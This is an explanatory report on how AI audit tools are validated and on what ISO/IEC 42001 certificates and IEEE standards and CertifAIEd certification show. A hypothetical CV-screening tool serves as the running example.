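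Some also doubted the methods used in popular tools. SHAP, which had the largest GitHub following of the performance-analysis tools, uses game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. For the CV tool, it might attribute part of a low ranking to a career gap. Ojewale and colleagues cite researchers who argue that these estimates are easy to misuse and may not be suitable for showing people how to change a decision. A tool's popularity with programmers is therefore weak evidence that an applicant can rely on its results.

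Ojewale and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and all but five of the interviews were in North America. The tools they studied are mostly English-language and Western. The study is therefore a better guide to what North American auditors need than to which tools exist worldwide. It also predates most of the software that now uses language models to carry out audits.

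### What later counts add

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with the same method, so later totals don't show how fast the number of tools has grown. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 entries in the OECD catalogue on 17 July 2025. The catalogue covers much more than audits. One system added in June 2026, for example, detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. Anyone can submit a tool, the OECD's software automatically adds popular GitHub projects, and entries are removed after two years without an update. The OECD says in a disclaimer that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools.

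Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common objective in the catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness, while explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had far fewer tools. The earlier survey, by contrast, found more explainability tools than fairness tools. The categories probably account for some of the difference, because the OECD treats transparency and explainability as separate objectives and a tool for explaining models could fall under either. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels unchanged, and ChatGPT assigns some of those labels before a review. Their count is a reasonable guide to the catalogue's emphasis but weak evidence that few explainability tools exist.

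More tools now exist for harms discovery and communication, two stages that had almost none in 2023. *PASTA* (2026) describes programs that use language models to simulate how people might use a system and predict the harms, but that tend to overlook data governance, documentation and legal requirements. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examines software that generates test scenarios, detects failures and drafts the audit report. Part of its evidence comes from four practitioners who all worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, so it is too early to say that such software has filled the gap at either stage.

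*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that companies are using more toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but that many of these are poorly suited to particular products, industries and ways of working. For example, a fairness library may run well on the CV tool's logs without helping a product manager decide what to do about the result.

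### Who should use a tool, and when

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the perspective of organisations that build and use AI. They found 1,313 unique papers in two academic databases and added the tools from five earlier reviews, including the survey of audit tools. They selected the 226 tools that met their criteria and placed each in a grid of six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and nine stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after release.

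The tools are spread unevenly across the grid. Of those whose makers offered some evidence of validation, 78% addressed developers and 54% designers, but only 18% addressed leaders, 11% end-users and 10% affected communities. About 60% dealt with statistical modelling, against 17% with the initial decision about whether the system was worth building. None was meant to help end-users take part in that decision, and only one was meant to help affected communities do so. For the CV tool, this means a programmer has plenty of help measuring bias in the model, but recruiters have little help questioning whether the employer needs it.

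Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear who in an organisation should use a given tool and when. Their review probably understates the problem because they excluded papers that referred vaguely to "AI practitioners" or gave no interpretable role or stage, so the 226 tools they included are the ones with relatively clear instructions. The review cannot show what share of all tools are unclear, but an employer browsing a public catalogue would probably find the tools less clear than the review suggests.

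### Where the "two-thirds" figure comes from

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools lack even "suggestive" empirical evidence of usability or effectiveness. Their source is the 2025 review, which shares several authors with their paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the claim.

Usability here means how easily practitioners can adopt a tool, and effectiveness means whether using it brings the claimed benefit in the real world. The reviewers looked for any sign that a tool's makers had checked either one before publication, and found one for 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%). They report the remainder as 151 tools (63.7%), but subtraction gives 144, which matches their percentage, and the error doesn't change the conclusion.

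Their definition of validation matters much more, because it accepted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code. Model cards, for example, counted as validated because of two hypothetical case studies, although later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy could lead people to overlook other harms. So at most about 36% of the tools, and probably far fewer, come with evidence from their makers that they improve real systems.

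The count is also biased in the other direction, because a tool counted as unvalidated if its own documentation mentioned no validation, even if outside researchers had tested it later. Some of these tools came from experts who had consulted the intended users. The reviewers checked their labelling on a subset of tools and report high agreement on stages and roles (0.88 and 0.82 out of 1), but they give no score for the validation label, which the two-thirds figure depends on. The safest reading is that most makers publish no evidence that their tools work. The review did not try to determine whether most tools fail.

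### Questionable measures inside official tools

Government endorsement does not guarantee quality either. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed more than 30 tools and related documents, mainly from governments and international organisations. Of the 18 that fully met its definition of an AI governance tool, seven mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME (which explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model around it) and fairness tests based on the US four-fifths rule.

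The four-fifths rule is the most instructive case because it can be hard to spot. Only one of the 18 tools seemed to name it, but several referred to software that either includes the 80% benchmark or is based on research that does. One function in AI Fairness 360 draws on a 2015 paper that turned the rule into a general measure of disparate impact. An employer in Singapore or Chile that used such software on the CV tool could end up with a threshold designed for US enforcement.

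Kaye and Dixon's 39% figure counts tools that mention the criticised measures. They did not test whether any tool gave wrong results, so it is not a failure rate. The US Government Accountability Office was included because it gave AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider, although that library contains many functions unrelated to the four-fifths rule. A document from Singapore's financial regulator suggested SHAP or LIME but warned that they could introduce bias themselves, whereas Singapore's AI Verify software includes a SHAP component. The whole OECD catalogue counts as one of the seven, and 15 of its entries feature the criticised measures. The study is good evidence that official bodies pass along contested methods, often without saying where they are appropriate, but it covered only 18 tools, so it can't establish how common the problem is worldwide.

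Kaye and Dixon want makers of assessment tools to publish validation results, suitable and unsuitable uses, costs, funding and a way to complain. These are modest requirements. For example, an employer who knew that a fairness test came from US enforcement practice could at least ask whether it made sense outside the US.

### Attempts to close the gap

Kim and colleagues tried to build a more complete assurance framework. An outside assessor identifies the people in each of the six roles, interviews them about each stage of the system's life, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates the process and its outcomes separately on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", and writes a report with an overall grade and recommendations. For the CV tool, the assessor would look at how the vendor had tested for bias as well as what the tests found. Kim and colleagues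 call anyone outside the team responsible for the system a third party, which is looser than the ISO/IEC definition and could include another department of the same company.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn, and the other was a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and found problems that a test library would miss. The document tool existed because executives wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out.

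After a ten-minute presentation, most of the six experts in assurance, auditing or governance found the framework comprehensive and thought that professionals could learn to use it. One considered it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. An end-user in the housing pilot struggled with the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

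This is useful early evidence, but it is weaker than the label "validation" suggests. The researchers applied their own framework, and they used the first pilot to design the rating scale, so that pilot could not independently test the scale. Neither pilot collected data on model performance or other outcomes, which leaves half of the framework largely untested. The researchers interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, and accounting firms stand to gain from a market in AI assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their evidence as exploratory.

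Trust marks are a simpler response, in which an organisation that meets a scheme's criteria displays a label. Papademas and colleagues found 24 of them in the OECD catalogue. Most concentrated on testing and monitoring finished systems, with much less on design or data collection, and they were mainly aimed at data scientists, developers and business leaders. Such a mark might show an employer that the CV tool had passed a bias test, but it would come too late to influence which past hiring decisions the vendor used as training data. Papademas and colleagues recommend criteria for the design stage, staff training and independent audits. They did not examine whether systems with marks behave better than those without, so their evidence does not show that either the marks or the recommendations are effective.

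### What a proper validation study would look like

The evidence a tool needs depends on what its maker claims. Ordinary software tests can show that a fairness library calculates selection rates correctly, but showing that it makes hiring fairer requires a study of hiring. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), by Berman, Goyal and Madaio, proposes developing a framework for evaluating effectiveness, and Kuehnert and colleagues add that affected communities should help decide what counts as effective.

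To test an audit kit for hiring software, for example, researchers could prepare copies of a CV-screening tool, some with known faults, such as marking down career gaps or ignoring foreign degrees, and others with no known faults. Auditors would then apply the kit without knowing which copy they had. The results would show how often the kit catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. If two auditors examined each copy, researchers could also check whether they reach the same finding.

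How far a buyer can trust a pass depends on those rates and on how common faulty tools are. If 20 out of 100 tools on the market are faulty, a kit that catches 80% of faulty tools and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will pass 72 sound tools and 4 faulty ones, so about 95% of the tools that pass are sound. If 50 of the 100 are faulty, it will pass 45 sound tools and 10 faulty ones, and the figure drops to about 82%.

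Finding planted faults still doesn't show that the kit improves real products, because a vendor may read the report and change nothing. Kim and colleagues say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over time, in which researchers use the framework, help the organisation carry out the recommendations, and compare the results with another approach or with normal practice. For the hiring kit, researchers could randomly assign some vendors' teams to use it and the others to keep their usual checks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) concerns trials of AI assistance, but much of its advice carries over. Researchers should balance the groups on relevant expertise, score everyone's work by the same criteria, and check that the comparison group hasn't obtained the kit. The main outcome should matter to applicants, such as whether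 the team removed a serious fault within a year.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the teams would fix the fault anyway and the kit would raise that share to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.50)² ≈ 55

That is about 110 teams in total. By comparison, the interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments.

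*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tested whether memorable stories helped practitioners identify harms, compared with ordinary stories or no support, and followed up with a survey two months later. The researchers deliberately recruited people who did not already prioritise responsible AI, which matters because volunteers who care about the subject may do well with any tool. But the study measured engagement, so it can't show whether anyone's product became fairer.

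The main objection to this is cost. Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that toolmakers have limited resources and that a narrow focus on validation can stifle innovation. The kit and the systems it was meant to assess might also change before a trial lasting several years ended. Tests with planted faults are cheaper and can be repeated with each new version, so it is reasonable to expect them from anyone who sells an audit kit. Full trials make more sense for the few tools on which a regulator or certification scheme relies, since a weakness in one of those would affect every system it assesses.

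## What does an ISO certificate for AI show?

Companies that advertise an ISO certificate for their AI usually mean ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023. ISO (2023) wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI.

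Under clause 4, the organisation sets the boundaries of its management system, identifies who has an interest in it, and decides which of their requirements it will address. For the CV tool, the interested parties include applicants, but the vendor decides which of their requirements to address. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, and clause 6 covers planning for risks. The remaining clauses cover staff, skills and records (7), carrying out the plans (8), monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (9), and correcting faults (10).

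Most of the AI-specific work is in the planning. In a risk assessment, the organisation estimates how likely a problem is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society. It then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. A separate impact assessment covers only the consequences for people and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The CV vendor's risk assessment might record that the company would lose customers over a discrimination claim, while its impact assessment should record that parents with career gaps could miss out on interviews.

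The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to check that it has not missed anything necessary. Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls in the list under nine objectives. According to the training firm RiskProfs, their subjects include data, system development, transparency to users and relations with suppliers. None of the controls is automatically mandatory. The organisation records the ones it needs in a statement of applicability and must justify what it includes and leaves out. For example, a vendor that builds everything itself might exclude a control on suppliers. Managers must also approve any remaining risk. ISO notes in its definition that a control may not always have the intended effect.

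### One certification, from scope to renewal

To apply for a certificate, the CV vendor first proposes a scope, such as "development and support of CV-ranking software". If the vendor also sells a chatbot that interviews candidates but leaves it out of the scope, the certificate won't cover it. The certifier checks the proposed scope, works out how much audit time it needs and picks a team. It also has to ask whether the vendor will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The audit may go ahead without that material unless the team needs it to audit the management system properly, in which case IEC requires the certifier to postpone the audit until the vendor grants access.

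The first stage is mainly a document review to establish whether the vendor is ready for the second. For the CV tool, the auditor would read the AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessment and statement of applicability, and check that they are consistent. If the impact assessment lists career gaps as a risk but no control addresses them, the auditor would ask the vendor about it.

In the second stage, the team looks at what people do. It interviews staff and samples records, usually on site, although parts of an audit can be remote. It might pick several releases of the tool and ask for the bias test that the vendor's procedure requires, the results, and the name of the manager who approved them. It would also look at complaints, training records, the vendor's internal audits and the minutes of its management review.

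A failure to fulfil a requirement is a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, calls a nonconformity major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. A vendor's failure to carry out any impact assessment would probably be major, while one missing signature among a dozen would probably be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier has to verify that the vendor has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the vendor only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

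The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification audit at the end, according to the Swiss certifier SQS (*ISO/IEC 42001*). A vendor that retrains its model every month would release about 36 versions in that time.

### What the audit could leave unmeasured

The process doesn't require the auditor to calculate the CV tool's impact ratio. The auditor checks whether the vendor has a sound way of assessing risk and follows it, but the vendor sets the criteria. In the earlier example, the tool let through women at 0.76 times the rate for men. A vendor with a limit of 0.70 would record this as acceptable and one with a limit of 0.80 would have to act on it, but both could pass the audit. A third vendor might monitor only how often recruiters agree with the ranking, and never collect data on applicants' sex.

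A good auditor could challenge the third vendor. ISO requires a risk-assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and it is hard to see how a hiring company could validly assess the risk of sex discrimination without data on sex. The vendor's AI policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so if a customer uses the tool in New York City, where the law calls for an impact ratio, the auditor can ask how the vendor handles this. But these challenges depend on the auditor's judgement, and another auditor might accept a written explanation of why the data were too sensitive to collect.

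Sampling leaves a second gap. Suppose the vendor released twelve versions last year and skipped the bias test for two of them. If the auditor picks four releases at random, the chance of missing both faulty ones is

C(10,4) / C(12,4) = 210/495 ≈ 0.42

So the audit would miss the problem about 40% of the time, even if the auditor read every sampled file perfectly. Sampling eight of the twelve files would reduce the chance of missing it to about 9% but double the work.

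### Who holds the certificate, and for what

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, states clearly what its ISO certificate for AI covers. The certificate, announced in November 2024, applies to four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (text extraction from documents) and Transcribe (speech to text). It doesn't cover what customers build with those services, such as a CV tool that runs on Bedrock. The first surveillance audit, a year later, ended with no findings.

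Other holders include Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the training company AI CERTs. Some holders are much more like the CV vendor. iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) describes Dynascale, a group that makes AI and workforce-management software for hotels, shops and other employers. The British Assessment Bureau audited it for information security and AI together and found no nonconformities. That reflects well on the company's management but doesn't show how the software treats the people it is used on.

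Press releases tend to blur this difference. The employment company G-P (2026) announced that its certificate was "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment". Aventra Group went further in *Among the Giants* (2026), promising that business customers could skip months of vendor review. A customer that skipped its review of the CV tool would be relying on auditors who may never have checked the tool's rankings for that customer's kind of vacancy.

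The number of organisations that hold the certificate is harder to find. Aventra put it at fewer than 400 worldwide in October 2026, but Aventra had just been certified itself and had a reason to describe the group as small. The annual ISO Survey includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). It counts valid certificates from accredited certifiers at the end of 2025, when ISO 9001 had 1,611,729.

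Official counts of ISO certificates need careful reading. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows ISO 9001 certificates rising from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. A real increase of 76% in one year is implausible for a standard that is decades old, so most of the rise probably came from better reporting. The 2024 figures draw on a global database that Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). They also exclude any certificates issued without accreditation.

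### Rules for the certifiers

For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certifiers followed ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and no international standard set out what an AI auditor needed to know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, does this by adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 without replacing it.

Under these rules, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. Auditors also need recent experience of auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three complete audits. The team must cover the whole scope, including the client's industry and the relevant methods, but no individual has to know every branch of AI. IEC names several documents that the team should know,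 including ISO/IEC's technical report on bias. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must also be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed.

The other main concern is independence. A certifier may not advise a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if they are called "inspections". It may teach public courses if they contain only general information. These limits are stricter than the word "external" suggests, although the client still pays for the audit.

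The certificate must state which version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A buyer can then ask the CV vendor for that statement and check whether it excludes any controls that matter for hiring. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the vendor cannot use it to label the software "ISO-certified AI".

One year of work related to AI is little preparation for judging whether somebody else's bias testing is adequate, especially since a year spent buying chatbots might count. But IEC sets minimum requirements, and a certifier can ask for more.

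Certifiers now have to comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to offer accredited certification, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Accreditation bodies typically check this by examining a certifier's procedures and staff records and watching its auditors at work. The US accreditation body, ANAB, publishes a list of applicants and invites comments on them, so a certifier's dissatisfied clients can object. Canada's national accreditation body ran a pilot before it accredited its first certifier for AI, according to Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025).

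The number of accredited certifiers is growing, but from a small base. By March 2026, BSI had added American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones (BSI, 2026). *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers for this standard by September.

### ISO/IEC documents closer to measurement

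None of the main ISO and IEC documents on AI sets a general pass mark for an AI system. The technical report on bias, for example, describes several ways to calculate a disparity, including some that conflict with each other. The documents also differ in status. A technical report only provides information, a technical specification can contain requirements but is more provisional than a full standard, and some full standards contain only guidance.

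| Document and edition | Subject | What it gives | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Bias | Sources of bias and a choice of metrics | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Classification performance | Methods for measuring and comparing models | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Robustness of neural networks | An overview of methods | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks | A method based on mathematical proof | Left to the user |
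| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Quality of AI systems | A list of qualities with definitions | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) | Testing AI-based systems | Guidance on test techniques | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Impact assessment | Guidance on carrying out and recording one | None |

The document on classification is probably the most useful for calculating a result. It covers accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, and measures that count different kinds of mistake separately. If only 20% of applicants can do the job, a CV tool that rejects everybody is 80% accurate but finds none of the capable ones. A method that required the vendor to report mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances separately would reveal this, but somebody would still have to decide how many capable applicants the tool may reject.

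Robustness has the same problem. With the method in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a vendor could try to prove that small changes in an input, such as 5.2 years of experience instead of 5.0, never change an applicant's score by more than a set amount. A proof covers every value in the range, which no number of tests can do. But the vendor chooses the range and the permitted change in score, and a proof about years of experience does not show how the tool evaluates a foreign degree.

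ISO/IEC 25059 extends an existing model of software quality with characteristics such as transparency and the user's ability to intervene. This helps a vendor and a customer agree on which characteristics they are discussing, but they need other documents to measure them. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment. It can help the CV vendor work out who might be harmed and what to record, but it contains no requirements for a certifier to certify against.

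Several of these documents are likely to change, so a contract that cites one should give the edition. By 2025, the AI committee was turning the specification on classification into a full standard that would also cover recommendation and other tasks, and was writing a new series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO/IEC 42001 is more settled. The anonymous tracker AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* found no revision planned for 2026, and Europe has adopted it as a European standard, with a Slovenian edition listed by SIST (2026). Meeting the standard does not by itself show compliance with the EU's AI Act, as the certifier DQS acknowledges, and the European bodies have written a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for that purpose.

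### Do management certificates improve outcomes?

Companies have held AI certificates for only about two years, so the best evidence on their effects comes from older standards of the same kind. The effect of certification is hard to measure because well-run firms may be more likely to apply. *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002) compared 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 others over several years. The certified companies did better, but their performance did not improve after certification, which suggests that the better firms had chosen to certify.

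Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so some of the growth could still be due to, for example, an ambitious new manager who introduced both the standard and better products. Most of the clear gains were also commercial, whereas an AI certificate is supposed to protect people outside the company.

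ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is a closer comparison because pollution also affects people outside the company. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones complied better with the law. *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* (Barla, 2007) used monthly discharge data from 37 plants. It found that certification did not reduce suspended solids or the volume of waste water, and that the results for organic pollution varied from plant to plant. The American study has the larger sample, but the Canadian one measures discharges directly, which is more like measuring the CV tool's shortlists.

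Part of the variation comes from firms that certify without changing much. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) examined nine certified organisations and found a good deal of ceremony and paperwork that had little to do with daily work. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well performed better environmentally than those that had implemented it poorly. Both groups held the same certificate, so a buyer could not have used it to tell them apart.

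Customers seem to have some influence on which group a firm ends up in. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of certified firms in China, found that firms followed the quality standard more faithfully when customers monitored them and were likely to penalise lapses. If that holds for AI, Aventra's offer to let customers skip their own reviews would remove one of the things that make a certificate worth having.

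All of this evidence is by analogy, and if anything it probably makes AI certificates look better than they are. Environmental researchers could use emissions data that regulators already collected from both certified and uncertified plants, but there is no comparable record of impact ratios for hiring tools. A proper test of ISO/IEC 42001 would require collecting shortlisting data from vendors before and after certification, and from similar vendors that never applied.

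### The case for process rules

The speed at which AI changes is still a good argument for certifying management. A test result for the March version of the CV tool may be out of date by April, but a rule that the vendor must test every version before release still applies. The same rule can cover a ranking model today and a language model that summarises candidates next year, even though the two need different metrics. ISO gives systems that keep learning during use as one reason why AI needs special management, and it deliberately does not prescribe how organisations should run their processes.

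Process rules also cover problems that metrics can't detect. A vendor's tool can have excellent shortlisting figures even if nobody has the authority to withdraw it when those figures get worse. An auditor can find this out in an afternoon by asking who would withdraw the tool and whether they have ever done so. Process rules also help smaller companies, for which a fixed test suite designed for a large cloud provider might be useless or unaffordable.

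New technology is a reason to let the vendor choose among test methods, but it doesn't explain why the vendor should also decide, alone and in private, how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. A standard could leave the method open and still require the vendor to publish its limit and its latest result. The existing rules leave room for this. IEC allows a certification scheme for AI products to reuse the management certificate instead of repeating its checks, so the product assessor can spend the time on the tool itself.

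## What do IEEE and national organisations add?

A company can hold an ISO certificate for AI management without anyone having measured its products. IEEE partly fills that gap. It has standards for designing AI systems and grading their transparency, and it certifies individual products. National organisations have mostly produced guidance or test software, and Britain has decided that certification should wait.

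### A design process and a transparency scale

IEEE's 7000 series deals with ethical questions about AI and other autonomous systems. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for building people's values into a product from the start. The design team works out how people will use the product, asks those it will affect what matters to them, and ranks the resulting values. The team turns these values into ethical requirements, and the requirements into features or safeguards it can test. It also records which value each safeguard is based on.

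For the CV tool, the vendor might interview parents returning to work who don't want a career gap to count against them. The team could write a requirement that removing a gap must not move the CV more than a few places in the ranking, and test this before each release. An auditor could then trace the test back to the interviews.

An assessor can check fairly easily that a company followed this process, but that doesn't show that it chose the right values. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *AI Watch*, a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. IEEE 7000 requires companies to give legal requirements priority but is otherwise neutral about values. A vendor that listened to the parents' concerns and then ranked them below recruiters' time could still conform. The standard also concentrates on early design and is less helpful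 once a product is in use.

IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper explaining the draft they worked on, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) define transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. To make this testable, each level describes a property, and the assessor only has to establish whether the system demonstrably has it.

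For users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined. Designers can skip levels, so a system with a "why" function may have no manual. For investigators, each level builds on the one below:

1. a recording of the events around an accident
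2. a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs
3. a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions
4. the reasons for those decisions
5. tools for exploring the log

These are shortened definitions for robots, so applying them to hiring software takes some interpretation. The final standard came out in March 2022 and is free to read, according to IEEE (2022). It also covers software, and IEEE's introduction uses credit scoring as an example. The table grades a fairly well-documented version of the CV tool.

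| Group | What the vendor provides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Users (recruiters) | A manual and a button that explains a candidate's ranking | 1 and 3 |
| General public (applicants) | A notice, before they apply, that software will rank them | 1 |
| Certifiers | A description of the tool and of how the vendor validated it | 2 |
| Investigators | Stored CVs and vacancies for replaying a ranking, and a time-stamped log in the vendor's own format | 2 |
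| Lawyers and expert witnesses | An ISO 9001 certificate and an ethical risk assessment | 2 |

The tool does best for recruiters, who can ask why a candidate ranked 40th. The candidate doesn't operate the tool, so she can't ask and probably belongs with the general public. An assessor who counted her as a user would have to report that she gets neither a manual nor an explanation. The choice of group therefore matters more here than the choice of level.

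A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant", and want the full set of grades reported with the evidence for each. They don't set a pass mark, so a company should decide which levels it needs through an ethical risk assessment and explain why it doesn't need the higher ones. In one of their examples, a maker of hospital cleaning robots leaves out the "why" function because its robot has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. A CV vendor would find it harder to justify leaving applicants at level 1.

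An assessor could also confirm that the "why" button exists without showing that its answers match how the tool ranks people, even though the definition requires honesty. A language model can now fluently answer almost any such question, which makes the feature easier to add and its honesty harder to judge. Soler Garrido and colleagues found the top levels difficult to assess systematically and thought words such as "detailed" and "appropriate" needed more precise definitions. Winfield and colleagues themselves cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

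### How IEEE certifies a product

IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, grew out of work that began in 2018. *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Process*, from the association's standards arm (IEEE SA), describes four phases. In the first, the vendor meets an IEEE-authorised assessor, explains what the product does and whom it affects, and agrees on the scope.

In the second phase, they draw up an ethical profile together. They go through 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, and consider how the product might undermine or support each one where it will be used. The profile determines which of four sets of criteria apply: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The CV tool would probably need all four, because it handles personal histories and affects who gets a job.

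The assessor then gives the vendor the relevant criteria, and the vendor collects evidence for each, such as technical documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes or organisation charts. The assessor comments on the evidence and helps the vendor strengthen it. The vendor puts everything into a document called a Case for Ethics to argue that the system and its use are ethically sound.

In the last phase, a separate certifier reviews the case and reports how far it meets each criterion. If the certifier is satisfied, the vendor receives a certificate and a mark, and IEEE adds the product to a public registry.

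The separate certifier is an important safeguard because the assessor has worked with the vendor for months and helped to improve its case. The profile deserves particular attention because a certifier who accepts it has no reason to ask for more evidence on concerns it treats as minor. If the vendor and the assessor agreed that bias was a minor concern for the CV tool, the case could contain excellent evidence on privacy and nothing about women's shortlisting rates.

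The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed the 2019 versions of three of the four sets. The bias criteria covered organisation more thoroughly than measurement, and the reviewers wanted more guidance on choosing metrics and thresholds and on checking training data. The scale for scoring accountability evidence seemed subjective. IEEE has since published a fuller procedure for applying the criteria, which may have helped. IEEE could test whether assessors now agree by having several of them score the same case independently.

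IEEE does not publish a fixed price or timetable for certification because both depend on the size and scope of the job. The testing company TÜV SÜD issued one certificate based on the CertifAIEd assessment to Digicust after about a year of work, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*.

IEEE SA now also offers a cheaper option, described in *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. Trained assessors pay $999 a year for a licence to review products themselves and use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. The company whose product they review pays $499 a year to be listed in a register. IEEE SA calls this a basic review and states that it does not meet the requirements for certification. A recruiter who saw the logo on a CV tool's website could easily take "assessed"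 to mean "certified".

### The Vienna case

The first real-world test of CertifAIEd involved Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides energy, transport and other public services. Its energy business receives more than 1,000 emails from customers a day. Someone used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which took a full working day even at less than 30 seconds an email. The company trained software to do this, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. An employee still reads every email and decides what to do about it, so a mistake usually just sends a message to the wrong team first.

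IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna* gives the company's account, since its author, Dietmar Schabus, is a data scientist there. Five IEEE experts heard how the system worked and rated how likely it was to undermine each of the 26 values. They judged the system low-risk and the accountability criteria most relevant. Because of the low risk, the company had to address only 43 of these criteria, which ranged from technical matters such as error analysis to organisational ones such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The company's Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages.

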